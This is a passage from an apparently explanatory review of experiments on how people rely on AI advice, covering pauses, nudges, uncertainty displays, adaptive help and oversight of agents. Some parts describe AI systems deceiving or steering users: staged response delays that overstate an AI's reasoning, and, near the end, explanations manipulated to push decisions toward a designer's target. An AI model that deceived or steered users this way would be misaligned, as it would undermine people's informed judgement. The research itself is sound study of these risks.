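A researcher who saw only the first and last rows would correctly conclude that the pause had improved people's judgement, but would miss the unearned trust, without which people would have followed only 40% of the wrong advice. Park found that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones only "somewhat less", which fits either a mixture of better judgement and unearned trust or better judgement alone. Lebedeva and colleagues' result is even harder to interpret, because lower aversion to advice is an improvement only if the advice is worth following.

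Final accuracy can't settle the matter either, because on yes-or-no questions unearned trust raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If agreement with right and wrong advice rises by the same amount c, accuracy changes by c × (2p − 1), where p is the AI's accuracy. The 6 points of unearned trust in the example would add 4.4 points to accuracy with the 87% accurate diabetes model, but would lower it by 1.2 points with a model that is right 40% of the time.

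Some researchers recommend changing an AI's speed to influence the impression it makes. In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, a Maastricht University summary, Efendić suggests that managers calibrate response times so that staff trust predictions more. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow some tools down, but also warn that a staged pause can deceive people about how much reasoning lies behind an answer. Neither proposal ties the speed to whether the answer is right. The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested gave people time to think, but it also came with a message that the AI was processing the image, which gave them a reason to be impressed.

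To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary what people can think about during the pause and what they believe causes it. Everyone in these four groups would wait ten seconds for the same advice about the same patients:

| | The AI is "analysing the patient" | The advice is ready, but the page shows it after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Profile visible during the pause | Thinking and image | Thinking only |
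| Profile hidden during the pause | Image only | Neither |

Once the advice appeared, all four groups would see it with the profile and have the same amount of time to answer. If the pause works by making people think, people who can see the profile during it should follow less of the wrong advice, whatever they believe is causing the pause. If it works by improving people's opinion of the AI, people who believe the AI is analysing the patient should follow more of the advice, right or wrong, even when the profile is hidden during the pause. A fifth group could see the profile and the advice at the same time and get ten extra seconds to answer, which would show whether the time helps more before or after the advice.

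The experiment would have to be large, because an accurate AI makes few errors to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45% in how often people follow wrong advice, researchers would need about 1,560 responses to wrong advice in each group. If each person judged 30 patients and the AI was wrong about four of them, each group would need about 390 people, and more if some people consistently trust the AI more than others do.

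## Can a nudge be aimed at the cases where the AI is wrong?

A pause or a compulsory first decision usually applies to every case, including the many where the AI is right. The sceptical nudge in the earlier worked example cuts agreement with wrong advice by 20 percentage points and agreement with right advice by 7. By the break-even rule, it raises accuracy only where the AI's chance of being right is below 20/27, or about 74%. An AI that is right 80% of the time overall may have many cases below that threshold, and a designer who could identify them could use the nudge only in those cases.

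Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of being right on half of its cases and a 65% chance on the other half. On the harder half, the nudge gains 0.35 × 20 = 7 points from cases where the AI is wrong and loses 0.65 × 7 = 4.55 points from cases where it is right, so accuracy rises by 2.45 points. On the easier half, it gains 0.05 × 20 = 1 point and loses 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 points, so accuracy falls by 5.65 points.

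| Where people get the nudge | Change on the easier half | Change on the harder half | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 82.0% |
| Everywhere | −5.65 | +2.45 | 80.4% |
| Harder half only | 0 | +2.45 | 83.2% |

Nudging people only on the harder cases raises accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas the unaimed nudge lowers it by 1.6. The gain is small because the AI is right on about two-thirds of the harder cases, and the nudge makes people reject some of that correct advice. A signal that picked out only the AI's errors would raise accuracy to 86%, but a designer who had such a signal could use it to correct the AI directly.

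Real signals sometimes flag the wrong cases. Suppose a signal flags half of the cases for the nudge. If 80% of the flagged cases come from the harder half, the AI is right on 71% of them, and the nudge raises overall accuracy to 82.4%. If only 60% do, the AI is right on 77% of them, and overall accuracy falls to 81.6%. The nudge lowers accuracy if fewer than 70% of the flagged cases come from the harder half.

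The AI's own confidence is the obvious signal, but it works only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the AI is right in about 65% of the cases where it states 65% confidence. If an overconfident AI states 85% in cases where it is right only 65% of the time, its stated confidence is above the 74% line, so nobody gets the nudge.

The arithmetic also holds only if people treat the cases without a nudge as they did before. They may take a missing warning as a sign that the AI is right, and so follow its advice more often when it is confident but wrong. Or the warnings may make them trust the AI less in general, as may have happened when Rastogi and colleagues set the time for each decision according to the AI's confidence.

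### Planted errors and a traffic light for doctors

Training people to be careful with AI doesn't remove the need for such signals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each one. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, and the other half got recommendations with no errors.

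Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The grade covered the diagnoses a participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

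Only half of the recommendations in the second group were flawed. If the errors did no damage on the other three cases, a 14-point average loss overall means an average loss of about 28 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. No group worked without AI, so the gap reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the absence of the correct suggestions that helped the other group.

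The same research group then tested a nudge against this problem in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, every physician received three recommendations with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw a label with ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numeric rating and a traffic light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

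The trial's registration, listed under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes how the light worked. Three AI models each rated their confidence in the recommendation: GPT-5.1, which gave the advice, and two models from other companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 would average 85 and produce a red light, while ratings of 100, 100 and 97 would produce an orange one.

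A red light therefore means that AI models, including ones that did not write the recommendation, rated it as doubtful. Physicians without the nudge did not have this information, so the 7.6-point gain may come from the information as much as from its presentation. Comparing the nudge with the same three ratings shown as plain numbers would show what the colours add.

Qazi and colleagues also tested the label and the light only together. The gain more likely came from the light, because the label was the same for all six cases and so couldn't help a physician identify which three to doubt. In addition, an accuracy figure hardly changed how far people moved towards the advice in Kovach and colleagues' experiment.

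The errors that the researchers planted in the recommendations probably made the light look more useful than it would be in a clinic, because GPT-5.1 could detect reasoning that it would not have produced itself. A model may well be confident in its own mistakes, and other models trained on similar data may make the same ones. The light would then be orange or even green when it should be red.

Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so, as with Schemmer and colleagues' hotel reviews, the gain may not carry over to ordinary use. The same average can hide very different effects on good and bad advice, as this invented example shows:

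| Change in score on flawed cases | Change in score on sound cases | Average in the trial | Average if 90% of the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

A light that is mostly red on flawed cases and orange or green on sound ones should be closer to the upper row, but we can't confirm that from the overall score.

### When the AI states its own doubt

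Having the AI state its own uncertainty takes less computing than asking two other models for an opinion. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, with 404 people who answered medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Since accuracy rose while agreement fell, people must have rejected more wrong answers than right ones.

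The wording seems to matter. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) summarise the 2024 experiment as showing that an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did less to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Their own experiment varied how finely the AI broke down its uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web.

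| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step of reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. The shading showed how improbable the model had found each word, which isn't the same as doubt about a fact. A model may give "begins" a low probability only because "starts" would have worked just as well. Most words in a fluent answer are also easy to predict, so a mostly unshaded answer may look reliable even when its conclusion is wrong.

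The diagram of reasoning steps had a different drawback, which was that people who saw it checked less. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without going elsewhere. That would be reasonable if the uncertainty figures were accurate, but language models are often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers whose figures were good. An uncertainty display can therefore lead people to skip a check that would have told them more.

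*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to explain why an AI is uncertain. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty figure and two documents they could open. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim and with each other. Another group saw ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third saw no explanation.

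Explaining the uncertainty made no significant difference. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 32% of the time with uncertainty explanations, 39% with verdict explanations and 36% with neither. For right verdicts, the figures were 71%, 76% and 73%. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory, which is understandable because an honest account of mixed evidence has to include points on both sides. An explanation can also misdescribe the AI's uncertainty. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints the experiment, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.

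The certainty figure did influence people, who used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels, so the figure couldn't help anyone find the AI's errors. People still used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones (73.4% against 35.7%), so they must have relied on something else to tell them apart, most likely the documents. Participants named the documents most often as a basis for their decisions, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. There were only eight claims, so peculiarities of a few could have affected all of these figures.

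Certainty figures can also confuse people. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The AI judged this claim false "with 31% certainty", which sounds as if it thought the claim was probably true. The figure came from entropy, a measure of how evenly the AI spread its probability between "true" and "false". If certainty is 1 minus the entropy in bits, an AI that gives its verdict a probability of 81.5% has a certainty of 31%. A person who reads the figure as the chance that the verdict is right will reject advice that deserves some trust.

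Citations can mislead people as badly as signals of confidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model that cited sources. When the model correctly contradicted a physician's wrong answer, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time if no citation seemed to support it and 77% if one did. When the model wrongly contradicted a right answer, the physician switched 8% of the time without a seemingly supportive citation and 65% with one. So physicians whose first answer conflicted with the model's were much better at telling right advice from wrong when no citation seemed to support it.

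This comparison wasn't randomised. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, and those already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result differs from that of Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the documents seemed to help people find errors. People in that experiment had short texts beside the claim, and having to decide whether the verdict was ready to use gave them a reason to look for faults.

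### Choosing the help for each case

A system can change what help it gives instead of adding a warning. In the simplest version, it hides its recommendation when the person is more likely to be right than the AI. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that Noti and Chen trained a model to decide when to show people the AI's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and that people using the AI became more accurate. Ma and colleagues had similar results with predictions of people's incomes.

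Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, used the same two kinds of task but kept the recommendation on screen and selected the reasons that people saw. A simple prediction model's recommendations were right 76% of the time about incomes and 62% about reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact about a person might relate to the recommendation, for instance that ten years of education made a high income less likely. In a first experiment, these analyses didn't significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the recommendations, whether they saw the analyses all at once or one by one in random order.

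The researchers then built a system to choose among the analyses. It starts by settling on a target decision, which combines the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would have decided alone. Such combinations tend to be more accurate than either the person or the AI. The system then estimates how each analysis would affect the person and gives it a score:

score = log (chance of the target decision after the analysis / chance before it)

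If the person has a 40% chance of making the target decision, an analysis that would raise that chance to 50% scores log(50/40) = 0.22, and one that would raise it to 44% scores 0.10. The system also takes into account what it could show next, and it stops when no further analysis is likely to help. Because it optimises the chance that the person makes the target decision, it improves accuracy only to the extent that the target is right.

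The table compares people's accuracy with the selected analyses to their accuracy with other designs. The data come from a second experiment, with 447 people in the income task and 397 in the reoffending task.

| Selected analyses compared with | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | More accurate | More accurate |
| AI's recommendation alone | More accurate | No significant difference |
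| All analyses at once | No significant difference | More accurate |
| Analyses in random order | More accurate | More accurate |
| Analyses in order of each fact's importance | More accurate | More accurate |

With the selected analyses, people followed wrong recommendations less often than with any other AI design. In the reoffending task, they gave the AI's wrong answer less often than people who never saw its recommendation, so the system must have prevented some mistakes that people would have made on their own. Underreliance didn't change significantly compared with the other AI designs, and the break-even rule favours this combination.

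The improvement came from which analyses people read, not just from reading fewer. In the income task, the system showed about three analyses per case, compared with about five when they appeared in random order, but it still did better when the researchers showed every group the same number. When the AI was right about incomes, 51% of the analyses the system showed supported its recommendation, compared with 21% when the AI was wrong. For reoffending, the figures were 50% and 37%. The system was worse at recognising the AI's errors in the reoffending task, which may be why its analyses didn't clearly improve on showing the recommendation alone.

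As with the traffic light, it is hard to separate the effect of presentation from the effect of information, because the system had the target decision and the other groups got no help from it. No group simply saw the target decision as its recommendation. If the target is more accurate than the AI, showing it might have worked as well or better, and would have told people openly which decision the system was nudging them toward.

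### Choosing the help for each person

The 74% threshold depends on the person as well as the AI. Suppose a warning makes one person 20 points less likely to follow wrong advice and only 2 points less likely to follow right advice. The warning improves this person's accuracy whenever the AI's chance of being right is below 91%. If it makes another person 10 points less likely to follow either kind of advice, their threshold is 50%. When the AI has a 70% chance of being right, the warning raises the first person's accuracy by 4.6 points and lowers the second person's by 4 points.

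Swaroop and colleagues looked for such differences with logic puzzles about sick aliens. Participants applied rules to each alien's symptoms to find the best of several medicines, and got half credit for one that worked less well. The AI averaged 70% under the same scoring. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes without AI, with immediate recommendations, with delayed ones or with a random mix of all three. Half saw a timer that allowed about 60 seconds per alien. Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

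| Form of help | Accuracy, no timer | Overreliance, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per alien, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | – | 51% | – | 44 |
| Immediate recommendation | 77% | 41% | 74% | 59% | 41 |
| Delayed recommendation | 79% | 36% | 76% | 44% | 55 |

Time pressure made people who saw the AI's recommendation immediately over-rely on it more. They were still about as accurate as people who decided before seeing it, and they were 14 seconds faster.

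The average combines users with different results. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by how much they over-relied on the AI. With the AI's help, the half that over-relied less was more accurate than either the AI alone or people working alone, while the half that over-relied more generally was not. This comparison is partly circular, because following wrong advice lowers accuracy by definition. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and measured accuracy in the last ten, which suggests that over-relying was a fairly stable habit, at least within one session.

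Under time pressure, the over-reliers seemed to benefit from deciding before they saw the AI's recommendation, but only on hard puzzles, where their accuracy was 70% with delayed recommendations and 55% with immediate ones. On easy puzzles, and for people who over-relied less, the delay added time without clearly improving accuracy. A system could use this finding by delaying its advice only when an over-relier faces a hard case. Swaroop and colleagues didn't build such a system, so no one knows whether it would improve accuracy. The 15-point difference is an exploratory finding from the group that got a mix of designs, which probably included only about two dozen over-reliers under time pressure.

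Swaroop and colleagues also found evidence that mixing designs changes how people respond to each one. Without a timer, people who got immediate recommendations on only some puzzles over-relied on them more than people who got them on every puzzle. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, and they didn't find it under time pressure, when overreliance was already high. Results from people who always see one design may therefore not hold when a system switches between several.

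A system would also have to find out who over-relies on the AI. Personality questionnaires, including one on need for cognition, didn't significantly predict over-reliance, so the system would have to judge from people's behavior. Frequent agreement isn't enough evidence, because someone who often agrees with an accurate AI may be using it well. The system needs cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and in a clinic the correct diagnosis may not be known for months, if ever. One solution would be to mix in old cases with established diagnoses.

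In *Mix and Match*, Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024) model users as a mixture of several types of decision-maker, each with its own way of using advice, without putting people into fixed groups. They infer a person's type from a limited number of decisions, using Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all people follow the AI in 90% of disagreements and the other half in 60%. If someone follows it in three disagreements in a row, the odds that they are the first type are 0.9³ to 0.6³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. If they then reject its advice in a fourth, the probability falls to 46%.

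Lu and colleagues' model predicted people's decisions better than models that assume an average user. They optimised it to predict behaviour, and reported no test of whether using its predictions to choose which help to give makes decisions more accurate. A system can predict exactly how someone will respond to a warning without being able to tell whether the AI is right.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues did put a system to that test in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a system learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. "Offline" means that it learns from data already collected, so it doesn't have to try out bad choices on new users. The researchers first had 142 people make decisions about exercise prescriptions while the computer chose among four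 kinds of help at random. The situation included the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition, and the kinds of help included an explanation only and advice on request. The system then estimated a value for each combination:

value of a kind of help = expected reward now + best expected reward from later decisions

For each new decision, it gives the help with the highest value. The researchers trained one version to maximise correct decisions and another to maximise learning, measured with questions people answered afterwards.

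In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who used the version trained for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those with any other form of support. They could also do better than both the AI and people working alone. The gain appeared for people with both high and low need for cognition. This is the best evidence so far that fitting the support to the case and the person improves decisions, although accuracy alone doesn't show whether people followed wrong advice less often or right advice more often.

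The version trained for learning was less successful. It taught people significantly more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they had a low need for cognition. The researchers think this is partly because learning shows only in later questions, which makes it hard to tell from the data which piece of help produced it, whereas a correct decision is rewarded immediately. They also suspect that none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people much.

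The learned rules also showed that people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for advice when they had to request it. For them, putting advice behind a button is almost the same as giving none, which makes their decisions less accurate whenever the AI's advice is better than their own judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, by contrast, pressed the button for most of the film questions, even though the AI was nearly always wrong. A system trained on one task may therefore wrongly predict how people will use the same button in another.

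## What changes when the advice is a draft, a plan or a finished analysis?

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show that an AI can correctly answer the question as asked and still give an answer that doesn't fit the person's situation. A teacher asks an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps on its own, what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher reads through the agent's steps, sees that its price matches the aquarium's website, and tells it to buy the tickets. At the entrance, the aquarium asks for more money because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

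Designs made for a single yes-or-no decision would have done little for this teacher. Requiring a decision before showing the advice only helps someone who can form a first answer, and the teacher had no price in mind. More time wouldn't have helped either, because the teacher did check the advice but looked at the wrong thing. Even an accurate confidence score would have been high, since the price was right for residents.

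### Many decisions in one answer

A draft or an analysis contains many choices like the one about residency. Suppose an AI makes 20 of them and gets each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors. All 20 will be right in only 36% of its drafts. By the break-even rule, a design that makes people doubt individual choices has to reduce agreement with wrong choices at least 19 times as much as agreement with right ones. If one wrong choice spoils a draft, a design that makes people doubt the draft as a whole has to reduce agreement with spoiled drafts only 0.56 times as much as agreement with good ones (0.36/0.64). People are therefore usually justified in doubting a long draft, but they still have to work out which of the 20 choices to change.

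Reliance is also harder to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so researchers can't always sort it into right and wrong advice. Someone who keeps 18 of the 20 choices in a draft and rewrites the other two has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected it.

Checking AI output takes time, and the quicker methods can mislead people. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a full document, against passages a search tool had picked from it, or with a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at about the same quality. The explanation was also quick, but people trusted it too much and became less accurate, and long answers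 seemed to make this worse. Checking an AI agent's steps instead of its result can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six participants accepted a wrong result because the process behind it looked reasonable.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan, a list of intended steps, along with the text they produce. A plan is shorter than a draft, so checking it for mistakes might take less effort. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find mistakes.

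The study's 214 online participants each reviewed five pieces of AI writing: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, reorganised council minutes and a news summary. The researchers had planted an error in the plans for three of the pieces (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant extra steps), and each of those drafts repeated the error in its plan. Checking a draft properly took real work, because to verify the 521-word analysis of product reviews, for example, a person had to read the same 971 words of source material they would have needed to write it.

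Participants first looked at the work and rated how ready it was for use. One group then chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking from a list or in their own words. A second group named the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth only clicked to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. These questions direct people's thinking more than the original forcing designs of Buçinca and colleagues, which only held back the advice.

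Ghosh and colleagues counted people as over-relying if they accepted flawed work in their feedback. This was significantly less common after the questions about assumptions than after the what-if questions. People who answered no questions fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either kind of question worked better than asking none, although the paper's abstract credits the assumption questions with reducing over-reliance.

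The paper's appendix adds to the uncertainty because it contradicts the main text on two results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it reports lower accuracy with the assumption questions (33%) than with no questions (52%). It also reports that people did better on flawed work than on sound work. Swapped codes for right and wrong judgements would explain both contradictions, and the correct figures would then be 67% with the questions and 48% without. If the codes weren't swapped, the questions made people worse at the task.

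The questions didn't noticeably add to people's overall mental load, which was similar in all four groups. Participants rated the assumption questions as the least demanding, though only the difference from the combined set was significant.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a mismatch between what worked and what people liked, because users found the what-if questions more helpful, but the ratings for the two kinds of question didn't differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumption questions and four the what-if questions. The mismatch is clearer for the combined set, which people rated significantly more helpful than either kind alone, although it didn't reduce overreliance significantly more. A designer who relied on user ratings would therefore choose the longest set of questions, without evidence that the extra questions reduce overreliance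 further.

The interviews suggest that the assumption questions might help readers find where to start checking a draft. One participant had skimmed one and had no idea where to begin until the question pointed them back to a particular step. There they noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that the source material didn't contain. Unlike someone checking a single recommendation, a reader of a 500-word draft may not know where to look. However, participants only wrote feedback and didn't revise the drafts, so the experiment can't show whether the finished texts would have been better.

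### Obstacles in a chatbot

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chatbot, each with an obstacle in every exchange. They had 24 people write texts of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote with all six versions, with an ordinary chatbot and without AI. Participants later did 50 sums to clear their short-term memory, then tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentence from four similar ones.

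The table compares each version with the ordinary chatbot, where people rated their sense of owning the text at 2.00 out of 5.

| Obstacle | Change in ownership | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only asks questions | +2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts need 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | +1.92 | Yes | No |
| Replies are one sentence long | +1.38 | Yes | Yes |
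| Replies disappear after 15 seconds until reopened | +1.21 | Yes | No |
| User writes a tentative answer before the reply | +1.04 | No | No |
| User holds down four keys to read the reply | +1.00 | Yes | No |
| No AI | +2.71 | Yes | No |

("No" means that the difference could be due to chance.)

Of the six obstacles, the tentative answer is the closest to a compulsory first decision, and it was the only one that didn't clearly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that this was because the chatbot could still turn people's ideas into finished prose for them to adopt. Deciding first didn't help people learn in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments either. Recognition improved only with the two obstacles that never gave people a ready-made paragraph, so they had to put the text together themselves.

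All six obstacles made the work more demanding and slower. People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long when they had to write long prompts. With every obstacle, writing took longer on average than it did without AI, and people who wrote alone also had the highest average ownership and recall. Obstacles like these therefore make sense only if the AI still improves the text, but Chen and Gero did not measure the quality of the texts or whether people caught the AI's mistakes. The result might differ for longer documents, because most people can write 60 words in a few minutes but not a 20-page report.

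Some participants found ways around the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's own earlier replies. Others objected to how much they had to write for what they got back, including one who complained of having to supply 100 words to get 50.

### Marking the doubtful passages

Highlighting can slow people down just where the text may be wrong, rather than throughout, as obstacles do. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting in the early days of ChatGPT. 140 Accenture research staff each wrote two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output (Fortune, 2024). Depending on the version, highlights marked passages as correct, as possibly wrong or as leaving something out.

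Accounts differ in how much they emphasize the time that highlighting adds. MIT Sloan says it slowed the task significantly, and describes a moderate version with two kinds of highlighting as the best balance between accuracy and speed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* says that labels for possible errors and omissions direct people's attention without making them less efficient. Both can be true if only the heavier highlighting caused the delay.

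The highlighting tool was hypothetical, so the experiment tested how people respond to highlights, not whether software can put them in the right places. Placing them correctly is hard, as the misleading word shading in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment showed. Highlighting errors also wouldn't have helped the teacher, because the aquarium price contained no error.

### Showing the choices nobody asked for

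The teacher needed to see that the agent had made a choice about residency. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested ways of showing such choices.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's window, which they describe in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. While the agent works, Sidecar lists decisions that the user's instructions left open. For a website to organise a shared dinner, for example, the list may include the agent's choice of formula for the number of dishes. Sidecar also suggests ideas to explore and has its own chat, which can't alter the agent's work.

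Sixteen employees of a large technology company used agents to make short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. They waited a little over a minute at a time for the agents. They spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. With Sidecar, they also felt they made more progress during the waits, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

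The result most relevant to the teacher's problem is weaker. Participants rated how far they had noticed choices they hadn't asked the AI to make, and the median rose only from 5.0 to 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six people did describe discovering an unwanted decision while the agent was still running. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a real improvement, and a rating is a poor measure because people can't report choices they failed to notice. Pu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the videos and web tools. They also tested the list of decisions, the ideas and the chat only together, so any of the three could have kept people at the page.

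Choosing which decisions to list is hard because an agent makes far more than anyone wants to read about. A designer with no coding background saw notes about an algorithm that she was happy to leave to the agent, but she would have liked to know where it had got the font and the spacing.

After an AI agent had finished a data analysis, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at the University of Washington showed people other approaches it could have taken. Researchers can defend many ways of analyzing data to answer the same question. One of the study's two questions was whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and defensible analyses gave results ranging from negative to positive.

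The 48 participants, who knew some statistics, considered two questions. For each, they stated their belief before and after seeing results described as an AI's. On one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. On the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with a grid of the choices behind each one.

People gave the extreme result 0.28 less weight when they also saw the alternatives, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. Suppose someone starts at 0 and sees only a result of 3. If they move to 1.5, they have given it a weight of 0.5. If they instead see results of −2, 0.5 and 3 and move to 0.6, the weight on the 3 is only 0.2. Some drop is almost bound to happen, because people now have other results to move towards. It is still useful to know that they do move, since few of them thought of the alternatives on their own. When the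 researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis.

People who saw several analyses also ended closer to the middle result. The questions had no agreed answer, so it is impossible to say whether this made them more accurate. Ending near the middle makes sense if all the analyses are about equally good, but one of the extreme ones could be the best. People's ranges of plausible values hardly widened, although learning that defensible methods give opposite answers might be expected to make them less sure.

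Showing three alternative analyses seemed to produce most of the reduction in the weight people gave the advice. Showing nine lowered the weight by an estimated further 0.08, though the true difference could be zero. Experts had prepared all of the alternatives for an earlier benchmark, so the experiment didn't test coming up with them, which may be the hardest part. An agent that never considered residency when it looked up the price may also leave residency off its list of alternatives.

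### When the review time pays

Participants in the Washington study spent about 138 seconds longer when they saw several analyses, and they found the material harder and the display more demanding. If overlooking an alternative leads to an hour of repairs, the extra time is worthwhile if it prevents at least one such mistake in every 26 tasks. If repairs take ten minutes, it must prevent one in about every four tasks. This calculation excludes the cost of running the extra analyses, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't measure.

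People read Sidecar during waits they would have had anyway, so it needn't make the task longer, but it takes effort and time they might have spent on something else. One participant, working without Sidecar, used a wait to answer a manager's questions. Ghosh and colleagues reported mental load but not how many minutes their questions added, so we can't compare the time those questions take with the time Sidecar takes.

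Timing matters as well as length. A list of alternatives can appear after the agent finishes an analysis, because the user can run the analysis again, but when the agent is buying aquarium tickets, the list has to appear before it pays.

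## Can the same designs steer people where the designer wants?

A system that predicts how people respond to advice needs a target answer before it can choose what to show them. The system that selected GPT-4's analyses of incomes and reoffending used the answer most likely to be right. A designer could substitute any other answer without changing the rest of the system.

### Explanations made to order

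Li and Yin (2024) tried steering people toward both helpful and harmful ends in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants made yes-or-no decisions with an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how strongly each fact or word counted for or against an answer. These scores normally come from LIME or SHAP, two standard methods for estimating what each input contributed to an AI's answer.

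The researchers first built a model of how people use these explanations. For each of four tasks, they collected decisions from 42 to 80 people and trained a small neural network to predict those decisions from the case, the recommendation and the scores. It correctly predicted 65% to 79% of the decisions held out from training.

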